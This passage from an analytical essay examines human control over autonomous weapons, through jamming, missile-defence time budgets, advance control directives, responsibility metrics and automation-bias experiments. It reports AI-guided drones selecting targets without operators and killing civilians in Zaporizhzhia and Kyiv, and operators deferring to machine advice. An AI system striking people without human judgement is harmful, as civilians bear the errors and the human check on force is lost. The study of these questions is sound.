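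Firlej and Taeihagh concluded that legal review was the only check in the 2012 directive that officials couldn't waive in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 wording seems tighter, because the waiver no longer covers the separate duties to test weapons and review their legality. Human Rights Watch has asked the department to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and limit its use of waivers.

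Testing can check more directly whether a weapon depends on human input. The Department of Defense requires mechanisms against tampering, and its testers must check that later software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new "operating states" of the weapon. Changes to the table of how the weapon can move between states may require a new test of the whole system. For version A, testers could use this table to check whether the munition can go from circling to diving without the operator's consent.

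Firlej and Taeihagh warn that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. This is a bigger problem for the software that recognises radars than for the step that requires consent. If designers keep that step simple and separate from anything that learns, testers have a much better chance of showing that it works. Other governments would still have to trust the test results or be allowed to see them.

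Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that states tell one another which weapons they intend to use below the default level of control, and which exception they rely on. They also take up a 2013 proposal by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep "records of each engagement". A treaty organisation could request the records when it had enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation.

A useful record of the strike beside the clinic would contain the picture on the operator's screen, the target the operator marked or approved, the time they did so, and the munition's course afterwards. The operator's console would have to store this record, because the munition destroys itself. The state that launched the attack would hold the evidence, so the treaty organisation would need some way to detect forgeries. Outsiders might also struggle to find enough evidence to justify a request.

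Records are much more informative when an operator nominates or approves targets than when the operator can only veto a strike. An investigator can ask an operator about a mark made at a recorded time and compare the answer with the stored picture. If a veto system worked as intended and nobody pressed stop, the record contains no human act, so an investigator cannot tell from it whether the operator studied the street and decided to let the strike proceed or was asleep.

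## When there is no time or no radio link for human input

Nomination, approval and veto each take an operator at least a few seconds, and a fast missile can arrive sooner than that. A weapon in flight also needs a radio link to receive the operator's answer, and an enemy can jam that link.

### A time budget for one ship

Suppose a warship's radar stands 20 metres above the sea and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres. The curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. Radio waves bend slightly along that curve, and engineers allow for this with a simple formula. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first detect the missile is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres:

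4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) ≈ 27.6 km

The missile covers this distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and in about 31 seconds at 900 metres per second. If an operator takes 20 seconds to study a track and approve the shot, they have time for four approvals at the slower speed and one at the faster.

The crew gets only part of that time. Suppose the ship's computer needs 10 seconds to establish that the echo is a missile, the gun has to hit the missile at least 1 km away, and the shells take a second to fly that far. In the slower case, about 78 seconds remain, which is enough for three approvals. In the faster case, about 19 seconds remain, which is too few for one.

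The time available also depends on what equipment a navy has bought. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could detect the same missile about 235 km away, and the slower missile would then need 13 minutes to arrive. However, no navy can keep an aircraft above every ship.

If eight of the slower missiles arrive together, an operator who approves them one by one will have time for only three. But the operator could mark all eight tracks and approve them as a group. That would still be real-time human input, because a person picked out those eight objects. A ninth missile that comes over the horizon ten seconds later isn't in the group and needs its own approval. A crew that expects more missiles will be tempted to leave the gun in automatic mode until the danger has passed.

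Drones are often slower than missiles but cheap enough to send in large numbers. On 2 December 2026, 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). If 29 drones flew at a ship together at 150 metres per second and at the same low height, one operator would have about 167 seconds after the same deductions and could approve eight engagements.

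### Guns that fire without waiting

Navies solved this problem decades ago by letting close-in guns such as the Phalanx fire on their own while a sailor watches. Armies use active protection systems, which sit on armoured vehicles, shoot down incoming rockets and have to react even faster. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second, so the crew has no time to veto a single mistaken shot. The ICRC describes both kinds of weapon as supervised because their users can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. With half a second's warning, however, the crew can only choose when to switch the system on and, if something goes wrong, switch it off afterwards.

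At sea this is tolerable because there is usually little else for the gun to hit, but guns also defend cities. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reports that more than a dozen AI-guided robotic gun turrets stand near Kyiv. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer who works in the defence industry, explained that they destroy jet drones on their final approach by filling the air with shrapnel. Over a city, the shrapnel and the wrecked drone can fall on people. Anyone who fires such a gun has to weigh this risk against the usually much greater harm the drone would do if it got through.

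### Jammed links in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, operators often have time to choose a target but can't get a signal to their drones. A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't separate the operator's signal from the interference. A Ukrainian officer interviewed for *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) compared this to playing a second rapper over a recording of Eminem.

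When a drone loses its signal, its programming determines whether it flies on or returns to the last place where the signal was stable. The officer's unit has trapped returning drones by switching its jammer on and off until they ran out of fuel. It has also posed as drones' operators and sent them false commands. A weapon that waits for human consent therefore needs a reliable way to check who gave it, since forged consent could be worse than no signal.

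Jamming favours designs that need the radio link for less of the flight. In June, Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026) reported that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. Valle wrote that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Two months later, 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) quoted Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, on drones that complete their missions after jamming has cut the link.

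If the operator chose the target before the radio link failed, the drone only homes in on it, and the operator knows which vehicle it will hit. But a drone that loses contact 600 metres from the vehicle and flies at 30 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach it. Someone may walk up to the vehicle in that time, when the operator can no longer stop the drone.

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes a more capable drone used by a Ukrainian brigade, the Bumblebee from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software helps to recognise a target, lock on and guide the drone to it. The drone can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming.

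On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. An experimental AI system had guided it entirely, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Human operators still played a part by directing the drone beforehand, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

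Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that software chose the target, so the finding comes largely from one side in the war, but it rests on better evidence than the claims about the Kargu in Libya. Investigators recovered the drone's small Nvidia computer, and Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable. Such code can show what the software was searching for, but not that anyone in Russia wanted to hit that petrol station.

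The December attack on Kyiv is less clear. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that one jamming system over the city stopped the drones from using satellite navigation and another cut their radio control. He said the drones were therefore using their own guidance to attack essentially "anywhere". NV reported that the attack killed nine people, injured 47 and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy.

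Beskrestnov's account could describe two kinds of weapon. The headline of Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be*, suggests drones that come down wherever jamming leaves them, without selecting targets. But NV reports that the drones selected targets with on-board systems. The damage might look the same in both cases. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that analysts think Russia is using its daytime attacks to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

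Fibre-optic cable is an alternative to autonomy when radio links are jammed. Both armies fly drones that unreel a cable behind them, and jammers cannot interfere with the operator's commands it carries. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not work for a munition that circles over a distant district for an hour.

### Is a universal requirement unworkable?

Many military planners conclude that no rule can require human input before every strike. Under such a rule, a navy might lose ships, and an army would lose the use of many drones whenever the enemy had a good jammer. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) connects this argument with a wider expectation that planning, decisions and action in war will keep getting faster while human thought does not.

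The case for firing without human input is strongest for the ship. The enemy decides how much time the crew has, the crew may die if they wait, and the target is usually a missile with nobody aboard. An exception for defence against incoming projectiles, like the one Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, would cover this case and keep the general rule. The exception should depend on what the weapon shoots at, not on whether its owner calls the mission defensive. Otherwise an air force could claim it for version B, because the radars that version B attacks guide missiles at the air force's own aircraft.

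The exception also need not cover all close-in guns at all times. A single slow missile leaves the crew over a minute to approve a shot. A gun could be built to wait for approval in that case and to fire without it only when missiles are too fast or too numerous for the crew to keep up. But the extra change of mode in the middle of an attack could confuse the crew.

An attacker usually has more choice about timing than a defender. An air force that can't supervise a munition sent against a radar in a district where radio links are jammed can wait, use a different weapon or call off the attack. The ICRC reads the rule on precautions to mean that an attacker who could have used a weapon that allows supervision can't choose one that is too fast to supervise and then claim there was no time.

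Forgoing attacks has drawbacks. A radar that transmits for only 30 seconds allows at most one 20-second approval, and a radar that survives may guide a missile that kills an aircrew. An enemy who ignores the requirement for human input will also gain an advantage. But the planners' argument assumes that a weapon that has lost contact with its operator will still hit a worthwhile target. That may be true of a drone above a column of tanks in open country, but it is much less plausible in Kyiv, if Beskrestnov is right that drones there were striking more or less at random. International humanitarian law forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, even when the radio link is broken.

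### Limits fixed before launch

If nobody can intervene during the attack, the main substitute is to limit beforehand what the weapon can do. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. It would restrict all others in the ways shown in the table.

| Limit | What the user knows before the strike | What the user still doesn't know |
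|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships | The kind of object the weapon should hit | Which one it will hit, or whether the sensors will mistake something else for it |
| A limited area | The outer boundary of where attacks should occur | What will be standing beside the target |
| A limited duration | The latest time at which the weapon can strike | When it will strike before then, and what will have changed |
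| A limited number of attacks | The most strikes that can follow from one launch | Which possible targets they will fall on |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | That the place was empty when someone last checked | Who has arrived since |

The ICRC adds that users must be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time "to the maximum extent feasible". Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. Under this wording, a state could say that jamming makes supervision over an enemy district infeasible and give the munition a timer instead. A one-hour timer would prevent strikes after the hour was up, but not a mistaken strike in the first ten minutes.

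Shortening an operation can greatly reduce the chance that civilians arrive after the planners' last check. Suppose civilians turn up beside any given radar at random, on average once every ten hours, and then stay. The chance that some have arrived within *t* hours of the check is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 1% after six minutes, 10% after one hour and 59% after nine hours, the length of time the Harpy NG can search. The arrival rate is invented, and real arrivals follow market days and school hours. But the example illustrates why a check that justifies a ten-minute search may be unreliable by the end of a nine-hour one.

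The limit on civilian presence does the most to protect the patients in the clinic. It would keep version B out of their district, however many enemy radars were there. It would also severely restrict wars fought in and around cities. Taken literally, it would even forbid a city to defend itself with guns that fire without human approval, because its own civilians live there. The ICRC's list would need an exception for firing at incoming projectiles, or a person would have to approve the shots.

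The ICRC presents these limits as an extension of the caution it sees in most current use of autonomous weapons. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, for example, and some users put up barriers to keep civilians away. But an enemy can make the limits less dependable by hacking a weapon, deceiving its sensors or feeding it false signals. Restricting a munition to a search area, for instance, is of little use if it can't determine its position accurately.

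States have tried this approach with mines. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. For landmines, a 1996 protocol requires measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stay active. Most states then decided that such measures weren't enough for anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 they agreed to ban them completely. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions still permits certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself.

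This history supports the ICRC's view that limits may be enough for some weapons aimed at objects but not for weapons that people set off. It is an imperfect guide to version B, because a mine may lie forgotten for decades, while a munition of that kind may run out of power in an hour. But a mine, unlike such a munition, stays where someone put it.

### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a more detailed kind of prior decision, an "advance control directive", which would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do while people can't intervene. It resembles an advance care directive in medicine, which records which treatments a patient would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

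Devitt considers three situations. One person may be responsible for many machines at once, as with a swarm. A machine may act too fast for anyone to follow, as in defence against a cyber attack. Or it may act so slowly that people stop paying attention, as when an uncrewed submarine spends weeks crossing the ocean. The last case leaves plenty of time for human input, but a person watching an empty screen may not be ready to give it.

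Commanders would prepare in simulation, working through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow fast operations down and speed slow ones up until people could follow each decision. They would then write the directive, which would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions and actions the commander permits, the relevant law, and the risks the commander is willing to take. It would also state which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is.

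Once out of contact, the machine would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the actions authorised for them. It would record what it did and send the record to the commander when the link returned. A munition that destroys itself in its attack could report to the commander only if it could transmit the record before diving on the target.

For the munition in version B, a directive might permit a dive on one model of radar, forbid it within 300 metres of any clinic on the map, and require the munition to break off if two signals overlap. It should also state whether the munition turns back, lands in a field or dives on whatever is below if jamming disrupts its navigation. People can make that choice before launch, and a directive would force a commander to put it in writing.

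Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison is also a warning, because much evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life are complicated and change rapidly with the patient's condition. Devitt replies that, unlike people, who may change their minds, machines can be confined to a limited set of functions and won't depart from what a commander has authorised.

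Limiting the machine to a few functions helps because fewer unplanned things can happen. But circumstances can change after the machine receives its directive. A munition that follows its directive perfectly will still dive on a radar beside a clinic that opened in a tent the day before, if the directive mentions only clinics on the map. The ICRC argues that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because attackers have a continuing legal duty to do everything feasible to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

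Devitt argues that if a force is justified in using an autonomous weapon, it ought to have a directive so that others can examine the justification. Devitt does not claim that a directive makes any particular weapon acceptable, and the uncontroversial examples include robots that search collapsed tunnels for miners. The claim is modest and convincing. A commander who has signed a good directive knows the rule by which the weapon will strike and has thought about difficult cases, so they know more than someone who has only loaded a profile and drawn a box on a map, though neither knows which radar the munition will hit. Whether authorising the rule is enough to make the commander answerable for the strike is a separate question.

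### Control over the whole life of a weapon

Some people look for human control long before launch. In 2019, Australia presented other governments with its own approach, a series of stages that Devitt summarises. Law and policy guide the design. The next stages are testing and legal review, strategic guidance before deployment, the decision to deploy, and finally the decision to use the weapon, with its targeting permissions and rules of engagement. The armed forces must keep a record of decisions that others can audit.

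An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, takes this idea further by arguing that looking for human control at the moment of use is likely to fail too often, because that is when an autonomous weapon is most autonomous. People have the most control during political decisions, early design and research. Later they exercise it by testing the weapon and training its users. The essay concludes that the necessary control may be "nearly impossible" to achieve at the time of use alone, but possible over the weapon's whole life.

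This goes beyond Ekelhof's argument that commanders control a strike through the targeting process, because it includes people who may have left their jobs years before the operation began. It is right that these people determine a lot. Engineers can decide whether version B carries a camera that could detect a crowd, and no operator can add one after launch. But the engineers know nothing about conditions in that district on Thursday morning, so their control over the weapon's general behaviour can't replace a judgement about one strike.

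The essay's model is aviation. After a crash, investigators establish whether the user or the technology was at fault, then use the logs to find out who provided poor training or a faulty component. Such inquiries are much harder in war. After the strike in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had the computer and the code, but the people who had built, tested and launched the drone were on the other side of the front. Drone makers, unlike airliner makers, also have to design for an enemy who is trying to make their aircraft crash.

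Good testing and training would give the operator of version B a realistic idea of how often the munition makes mistakes. Suppose that in trials it mistook an airport's radar for a missile radar twice in every thousand encounters. A commander could use that figure to decide whether to launch the munition near an airport. But once it was in the air without a link, the operator would have no way to tell whether it was diving on a missile radar or an airport's radar.

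## Whether the person giving the input makes a real difference

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, imagine a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on. This would satisfy a rule that required only a human act before every shot. But the person has no idea what the weapon is firing at, and a wire from the bulb to the trigger could replace them. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates in Geneva, likewise deny that someone exercises real control by pressing "fire" when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

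It is harder to say what separates this person from a competent operator. A fighter pilot shooting at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot learns about that aircraft comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still think the pilot is in control, because he or she combines the readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. They think an operator needs enough information to make that judgment, but they reject the International Committee for Robot Arms Control's demand for "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, which they say people have lacked since at least the invention of the catapult.

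The pilot and the button-presser might act the same way on most days, each pressing when a machine gives the signal. They would differ when the machine was wrong, or when something it couldn't detect made the shot a bad idea.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much an operator adds. The measure depends on how well someone who knew everything the machine detects and recommends could predict whether a strike will follow. The operator adds nothing if these predictions would always be right, and the result depends entirely on the operator if the machine's output would not help in making them.

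Douer and Meyer put a number on this with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If an event has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. In the simplest case, Y is the machine's recommendation to strike or hold fire, and Z is what actually happens. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

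H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the strike before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once they know it.

Suppose the radar-hunting munition's software examines 1,000 emitters and recommends striking 500 and sparing 500. The operator overrules 5% of each kind of recommendation, refusing 25 recommended strikes and ordering strikes on 25 emitters the software recommended sparing. The total is still 500 strikes, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who predicts the operator's decision from the recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, so H(Z|Y) is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, or about 0.29 bits. The operator's share is therefore 0.29. The table compares this operator with four others who receive the same recommendations.

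| What the operator does | Share |
|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 |
| Refuses 5% of proposed strikes and never sees the other emitters | 0.14 |
| Departs from 5% of each kind of recommendation | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of the recommendation | 0 |

The measure tracks how much influence an operator has over which radars the munitions hit, not how well the operator judges. An operator who tosses a coin has complete influence and exercises no judgement, while one who studies every street, finds the software right each time and agrees with it scores 0. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an operator was careless. To assess the operator's judgement, an investigator would also have to know whether the software was wrong in the cases where the operator overruled it.

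The score also depends on which cases the analyst counts. The second operator in the table can only approve or refuse what the software proposes, so they have about half the influence of someone who can also order other strikes. But if the analyst left out the 500 emitters that the software did not propose striking, the recommendation would be "strike" every time and would be no help in predicting the outcome. Any operator who refused even one proposal would then score 1. A government could make its operators look very influential by publishing only how often they refused.

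### When the machine is better than the person

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that detects every object in an area and labels each as a target or not. The operator sees the label, has some independent information, and decides whether to attack. In their main example, one object in five is a target. They assume an ideal operator who knows how accurate the machine is and combines the two sources in the best way. The results depend mainly on sensitivity, which is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings from targets and from other objects.

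Douer and Meyer find that the operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. When the operator and machine are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind. The share also rises when the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently. An operator far more worried than the designers about hitting a civilian object, for example, has a reason to overrule even an accurate machine.

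Based on these results, Douer and Meyer say that simplistic demands for a human in the loop may be "misleading and futile". An ideal operator will, and should, agree almost every time with a classifier that is much better than the operator.

That is a serious objection to a rule that has a person only check the software's labels. It is weaker where the operator judges something the software doesn't assess. Suppose the software never mistakes anything else for a radar, half of the emitters are radars, and a fifth of the radars stand next to civilians. An operator who refuses exactly the strikes on radars next to civilians has a share of about 0.37 without ever correcting a label. An operator who noticed the clinic could have contributed this way.

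Douer and Meyer also find that approval and veto designs can give the operator the same share. This is because they assume the operator always decides, so the designs differ only in which decision requires pressing a button. The designs differ most when an operator fails to decide, as real operators sometimes do. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model leaves out time.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments with students at Tel Aviv University that tested whether real people behave like the ideal operator. In the first, 60 students played factory inspectors and judged whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic aid's conclusion.

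For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that an ideal inspector working alone would have been right 69% of the time. For the others the figure was 87%. Every student did 100 trials with each of two aids, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The first 50 trials with each aid were practice, and students learned after every trial whether they had been right.

| Student's task | Aid's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share |
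|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The prediction failed badly only for students who had a hard task and an accurate aid. They should have followed the aid nearly always, but they overrated their own ability and overruled the aid far too often. Their influence made the results worse than if they had ignored the rectangle and copied the coloured square.

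The second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two equally sensitive aids. The first aid was set to weigh mistakes as the students did. The second was set so strongly against missing defects that it showed red on about 80% of trials, and only half of the items it marked red were defective. The students' predicted share was 12% with the first aid and 73% with the second, while their measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students therefore had more influence when the aid's priorities differed from their own, but they again kept more influence than they should have with the well-matched aid.

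The experiments used a quality-control game in which no lives were at stake, and operators in war, unlike the players, rarely learn within two seconds whether they were right. The results still support the model's main claim that people defer more as machines get better. They also undermine the assumption that more human influence is always an improvement.

### Measuring one strike

Neither the model nor these experiments can give a score for the strike beside the clinic, because entropy requires many cases. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore propose two measures for a single past event. The first compares what a rational operator would have believed from the machine's information alone, from their own observations alone, and from both together. It equals

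D(both, machine) / [D(both, machine) + D(both, own)]

where D is a distance between sets of probabilities. The result is 0 if the operator's own observations changed nothing and 1 if the machine's information changed nothing.

The second measure rates how reasonable the operator's action was, given what they knew. It is *e* raised to the power of the difference between the chosen action's value and the best action's value. If holding fire was worth two units more than striking, the strike scores *e*⁻², or about 0.14. This comes closer to measuring judgement, but someone has to put a number on the patients' lives, and the score depends on the units they choose. Multiplying every value by ten would lower the score from 0.14 to almost zero, even though the operator's knowledge and action were the same.

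### Experiments on advice about force

People advised by a machine can err by accepting its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias, or by rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

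Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of a change was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among those with a little more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, and the figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure how readily people changed their answers after advice, which isn't always a bias.

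In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those where the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, they estimate that the cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for age, skill and attitudes to AI.

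The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it. But they were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The comparison also can't show that military training caused the difference, because the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets had been much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds. The test didn't cover cases where people overlook a danger because the machine hasn't raised an alarm.

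Rejecting a machine's advice can be as deadly as accepting it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much more deference in a simulation of drone strikes. The 135 participants saw a series of eight pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.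 The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but after the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 53.8%. If they had reversed the same proportion of right and wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they still used some judgement, reversing wrong answers more readily than right ones. Participants who reversed had been less confident to begin with, and those who thought the robot intelligent deferred to it more. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

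Over all trials, the participants' final identification matched the robot's about 79% of the time. If that rate was roughly the same for enemies and civilians, the participants' share under Douer and Meyer's measure is about 0.75. By that standard they had a great deal of influence, even though the robot's random answers had made them much less accurate.

The Tel Aviv students trusted an accurate aid too little, while Holbrook's participants trusted a useless one too much. Feedback may explain part of the difference, since the students learned after every trial whether they had been right and Holbrook's participants never did. The tasks also differed in other ways, and people with a shaky memory had some reason to consult a robot that appeared to have processed the pictures. But an operator who sends munitions into enemy territory is in a similar position to Holbrook's participants, because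 it may take weeks to find out what the munitions hit, if anyone ever does.

Familiarity with the adviser doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with a robot or a human assistant on simulated command tasks. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers to sacrifice to save civilians. Their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths. About half changed their answer, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human. When the assistant next gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

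Changing one's mind after hearing a moral argument isn't necessarily a bias. Every cadet received advice, so there was no comparison group to show whether some changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again. The speed of the second change is still worrying for anyone who expects an operator's values to be a steady check on a machine, though the human assistant swayed the cadets just as much.

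The conditions in all these experiments differ from those in a real operations room. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on reliance on AI, warns that studies with lay participants and unrealistic AI systems may not show how people use AI in their own work. Experienced officers might do better than students, or they might do worse after a long run of correct recommendations.

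### Patriot, Lavender and Minab

Evidence from real wars is less controlled and more disputed. Of the three best-known cases, only the Patriot shootings involved an autonomous weapon; the other two, Lavender and Maven, are decision-support systems.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated tracking and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft went wrong and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Patriot can fire automatically while its crew watches, or fire only with the crew's consent. Requiring consent would have given little protection if the crew could judge the target only by the mistaken label on the screen.

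Lavender is Israeli software that searches large databases for suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that people often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also reported that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must check independently that each target meets the legal definition.

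Kahn and colleagues side partly with the army. Relying on a Washington Post article from December 2024, they think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders required in a target. They say this in a footnote without examining the evidence, so the dispute remains open.

If they are right, people made a real decision about where to set a threshold. A commander who accepts names that are 90% likely to be correct expects about ten mistakes in every hundred and can't say which ten. If the original reports are right, a person also checked that each target was a man, but that check can't reveal whether he was the wrong one.

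The American Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. At the same output, each person handles about a hundred times as many targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran that began in February 2026. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel and had chosen some targets earlier, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each.

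One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

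The software's part in the Minab strike is therefore unknown. Outdated intelligence could have misled even a careful officer using paper maps. But if officials are right that somebody ignored warnings, the information needed to stop the strike was available, and the failure lay in how people handled it.

### What an effective review needs

Time is the most obvious requirement. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about pilots who supervise drones, describes a pilot who gets a rapid list of targets during a fight and overlooks a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as hostile. But extra time doesn't help someone who has nothing to examine. Holbrook's participants could look at the last picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol was no longer visible, and most of them still deferred to the robot.

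They lacked independent information, meaning evidence from a different source than the recommendation. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share in the outcome only if they add something the machine lacks, such as another source of information. For the munition, this could be a wide camera view of the street or a recent report from someone who had walked down it. A second screen showing the same radar signal in a different colour would add nothing. Stale data can also defeat this safeguard, because an operator who checks a recommendation against the outdated database it came from will find that the two agree.

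Having the software explain itself, which Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, may be less useful. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs in that research encouraged people to verify the output themselves. For instance, a console could prompt the operator to mark any civilian buildings before it displays the software's recommendation.

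Training probably helps, if the West Point results reflect what the cadets had learned. The nine-country survey suggests that a short introduction to AI might do harm, because people with a little background were the most easily swayed. Training also has to prepare operators for machines that are nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. If an operator handles 120 proposals an hour and one in 200 is wrong, a mistake appears every 100 minutes on average, after about 200 proposals that the operator was right to approve.

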